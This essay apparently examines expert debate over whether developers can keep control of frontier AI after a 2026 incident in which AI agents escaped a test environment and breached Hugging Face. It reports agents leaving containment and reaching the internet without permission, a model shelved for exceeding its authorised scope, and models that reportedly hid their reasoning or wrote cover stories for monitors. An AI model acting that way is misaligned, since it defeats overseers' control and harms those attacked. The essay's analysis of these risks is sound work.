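The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given hacking tasks, some of which may have been impossible. They had more time to reason than customers' agents get and none of the usual safeguards. The rate of misbehaviour in such a test therefore doesn't apply to everyday use of ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its review system for customers' agents would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

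The test is much better evidence of what the agents could do. Since July 2026, a company can no longer reasonably doubt that a group of agents would organise itself, leave a closed environment and break into a well-defended business with nobody directing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use, reproduced part of the attack, so these abilities weren't limited to a secret prototype.

The conditions of the test are also more common than they sound. A customer may accidentally give an agent an impossible task, and a company that runs a model with published weights may add no safeguards. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach similar abilities soon.

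AI companies themselves often run their newest models with the fewest restrictions. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage in the breach, because OpenAI had never released it.

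## What optimists and sceptics about control now say

After the incidents of 2026, some people who build frontier AI began to sound more like their critics. The two groups still disagree about whether developers can keep control, and so, often, do people who agree that AI is historically new.

### Twelve answers to two questions

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, thinks self-driving cars are a close precedent for frontier AI. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein in September 2026 that engineers train those cars instead of giving them fixed rules, and that a robotaxi should stay off the road if it could meet a situation they haven't solved (Infobae, *CEO de Nvidia advirtió*, 2026). If a lab couldn't contain its experiments, Huang said, "we have to shut the labs down" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*). But he expects companies to solve the problem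 by moving most of their resources from building capabilities to testing them. In October he also promised to stop supplying anyone who builds unsafe AI, though his general remedy was to speed up (Dina, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, 2026).

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet then, and engineers later made them very reliable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives LeCun's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as effectively zero and Yampolskiy's as 99%.

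Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, sees no precedent for frontier AI. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," he told the BBC in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He thought a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. Huang objects that Hinton's estimates aren't based on science. Hinton says nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but he sees that as a reason for caution.

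The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his co-authors focus on loss of control because it could be so severe, though they acknowledge that opinions differ on how likely it is. They would rather build AI that explains and predicts without acting on its own.

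"We do not know how to control any AI system yet," Jacob Coxon told the New York City Council on 5 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. He is right about full control but overstates the lack of practical control, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week without serious trouble. The Korea Times reports a more precise version of his claim: developers can't prevent models from forming their own goals and lack the safeguards to stop them from acting on those goals. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control on the current path, and said this could end in extinction. He expected an emergency "kill switch" to help only in the short term.

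The council also asked company representatives to estimate the probability of catastrophe. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer didn't know but considered even 1% unacceptable. She added that companies shouldn't train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. By that standard, OpenAI should not have trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, at least not with the monitoring it had. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* recounts that Politico had published Altman's view the day before that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. His view is compatible with Dwyer's if he meant small harms that people can correct.

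On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence work, published an essay on X. An Anthropic mathematician had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, made with an unreleased version of Claude. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that Wang said an "alien mind" that people don't understand had helped produce the proof. He found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without limits, or AI 1,000 times smarter than they are. But he strongly believed a good outcome was possible if the industry left its "default path".

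The table compares these positions with others from earlier sections. Few of these people have said directly whether frontier AI is unprecedented, so several entries in the novelty column are based on related remarks.

| Who | When | Is frontier AI historically new? | Can developers keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | April and September 2025 | Not enough to break the old patterns | Yes, mostly by ordinary means |
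| Yann LeCun | June 2023 | No, turbojets were a similar problem | Yes |
| Jensen Huang | September 2026 | No, self-driving cars are similar | Yes, and a lab that can't should close |
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | November 2023 | Yes, because developers can edit every part of it | Yes, more easily than they could control people |
| Dario Amodei | April 2025, September and November 2026 | Yes, in how little its makers understand it | Yes, if they slow down |
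| Sam Altman | September 2024 and September 2026 | Yes, perhaps the most consequential development in history | Yes, at a slower pace |
| Alexandr Wang | November 2026 | Yes, an "alien mind" | Hard to imagine if it improves itself without limits |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | Yes | Nobody knows |
| Yoshua Bengio | March 2026 | Partly, since it may leave less time to respond than climate change did | Not reliably, if it acts on its own |
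| Roman Yampolskiy | 2022 | Yes, it could redirect civilisation | Not fully, ever |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | September 2025 | Partly, though evolution also produced minds with unintended goals | Not superhuman AI built with present methods |
| Jacob Coxon | September and October 2026 | Yes, no other activity is as dangerous | Not yet |

Belrose, Pope and Coxon all think AI is new but disagree completely about control, so that belief doesn't determine someone's view of whether AI can be controlled. But everyone in the table who considers AI much like earlier technology is an optimist. That may be because people who look for precedents tend to think of machines that engineers eventually made safe. Someone who thought instead of the cane toads that spread through Queensland could agree that AI has precedents and still be a pessimist about control.

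Some of the November argument about "control" concerned who should make decisions, not whether developers can restrain a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes Altman calling it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if they lose all agency and control. Amodei replied, according to Business Standard, that he opposes letting AI govern, but that letting it work more independently on tasks such as drug discovery could save lives. These questions are separate, because a government could hand its decisions to a perfectly obedient system, and an agent could still break out of a test at a company that refuses to hand over any.

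### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers can keep control if they have more time. He gives two reasons for having changed his mind about speed. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same aims could have done catastrophic damage, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

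The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that Bengio chairs, includes a useful comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without collapsing the internet. So losing control of some software need not be a catastrophe. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face could look for a new flaw when somebody fixed the old one, which an ordinary virus can't do.

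Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying models to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways. If developers gained even "an extra year or two" and used it well, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
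2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of AI development.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks.

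Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the right choices could make the risks "very small", though never zero. In the terms used here, he expects good practical control but doesn't promise full control. He still opposes a pause but proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would give people time to react. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

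A waiting period that short probably wouldn't delay AI progress by a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the delay. If companies waited 60 to 90 days after every improvement from January 2027, AI would fully automate its own research about two months later than otherwise and take over nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait. Even so, his most specific proposal would probably provide much less time than he wants.

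Lifland also doubts that a year or two is enough. He expects making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He objects that Amodei says companies can safely build much more powerful AI but doesn't explain why he believes it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no account of how the company would find out. He also writes that evaluators aren't getting quite the access the companies promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

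### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, published in Axios on 24 November, is the most alarming recent account from inside the companies. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. They said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitors that read it. Employees were debating whether to keep such models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

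An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

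It's hard to know how much weight to give the account. Two dozen people are a small share of the staff, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. They could still be right, especially if they run the tests. But the article doesn't describe any test or give a failure rate, so "difficult" could mean one escape in ten thousand runs or one in three. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* also reports that Axios had no reply from executives to the claim that they would put profit before safety.

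Public evidence supports part of the story. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorised scope, and Anthropic's Hubinger had warned under his own name that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The claim about cover stories is more important because, if it's true, developers are losing the check that would have caught the Hugging Face agents. Outsiders can't test the claim until a company publishes the results.

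### What surveys show

A much larger group of researchers has answered questions about AI risk, but most of the answers predate the incidents. AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% responded, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis.

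*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main question from the previous round, which asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers answered at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure.

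Survey answers vary a lot with the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked another group of researchers only about disasters caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though that question includes those disasters. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect them to be able to automate every occupation until 2098. Percentages that depend this much on wording can show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but not how large it is.

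The results also depend on who answers. The audience of a Harvard event about AI risk was asked an adapted version of the extinction question, and their average answer before the event was about 50%. The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents people at frontier companies because they publish less than they used to.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Median 10% for extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment |
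| YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 American adults | 63% think AI is likely to become too advanced for people to control |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | 64% find it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years |

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) repeats the YouGov figures and adds that 85% of the chatbot users in the sample found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Of the three surveys, only the Cybernews one dates from after the Hugging Face attack, but it's small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of its respondents were more worried about how people will use AI, and that nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

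*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 experts to find the source of their disagreement. They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried tended to know the least about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or worried people might be more likely to look them up.

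*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* as finding that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was, but broadly agreed that AI at the time wasn't capable of it. The 2026 edition, published in February, again described experts as divided. Both editions use "loss of control" to mean that people have no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face attack doesn't meet that definition, because OpenAI regained control in July, but it makes the judgement about capability look dated.

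### Who gains from the warnings

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help. LeCun accused the company of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out openly available models. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, had also accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

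This charge is most plausible when companies propose to slow down together, because the leader would tend to stay ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that several companies now face an antitrust lawsuit that calls their plans "self-serving". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing before Anthropic's stock market debut, while others thought it asked for far too little. China's *Global Times* read the essay as an attempt to keep China out.

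It's less obvious that a company gains by admitting that it may lose control of its product. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, calls Amodei's January 2026 essay partly a marketing message, though not an insincere one. He says Anthropic's safety work has helped it win business customers, because they want reliable, controllable models. A warning that AI is powerful could help sell Claude to these customers, but they might go elsewhere if told that Claude may ignore instructions. Caution has also sometimes set the companies back, leading them to pause training and cancel a release.

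Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in its investor prospectus. This is weak evidence either way, because companies list even unlikely risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

People with nothing to sell have given similar warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely, and Turing and Wiener were worried decades before there was an AI industry. Coxon, who resigned before he spoke out, wrote that executives express more fear in private than to the press, which would be strange if the fear were a sales technique.

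The optimists have interests too. Nvidia sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away. Wang drew criticism because he runs one of the laboratories racing to build superintelligence. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos de la IA* (2026) reports that he defended himself by noting that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. Because people on every side have interests, a published log of what an agent did is better evidence than anyone's general assurances or warnings.

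### The disagreements of fact

Huang would close a lab that couldn't contain its models, and OpenAI's Dwyer wouldn't train a model without a strong case that it could be controlled. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept both rules. The four disagree mostly about whether today's companies already fail such a test, or soon will, and that depends on three factual disputes.

Optimists and sceptics disagree about how quickly AI's abilities will grow. Wang thinks the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, leaving specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much the same obstacles to take decades to overcome, because people gain such knowledge slowly, through experience in the real world. Wang's view will look better if the share of AI research that models lead keeps climbing until models also choose the experiments and check the results,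 and Narayanan and Kapoor's will look better if that share levels off while people wait for experiments to finish.

Optimists and sceptics also disagree about whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Belrose and Pope expect that it usually will, and that each generation of models can help check the next. One of the researchers who spoke to Axios expects models smarter than people to "trick us successfully", after which many current methods would stop working. Experiments so far have given mixed results. Training GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give misaligned answers to some unrelated questions, but in Anthropic's study, safety training in conversations didn't fully carry over to a model's work as an agent. Developers could learn more by leaving whole kinds of task out of safety training and then testing the model on them. They can't run such a test for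 the situation that worries sceptics most, in which a model has a real chance to take power and knows it.

The third disagreement is about whether clear warnings will come before an irreversible disaster. Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as such a warning, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect lessons from weaker systems to fail on stronger ones. People who expect gradual progress aren't necessarily optimists about this. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

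A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. Huang trusts executives to hold back a product they consider unsafe, and OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. But in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff had seen in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and the tests were still running in July.
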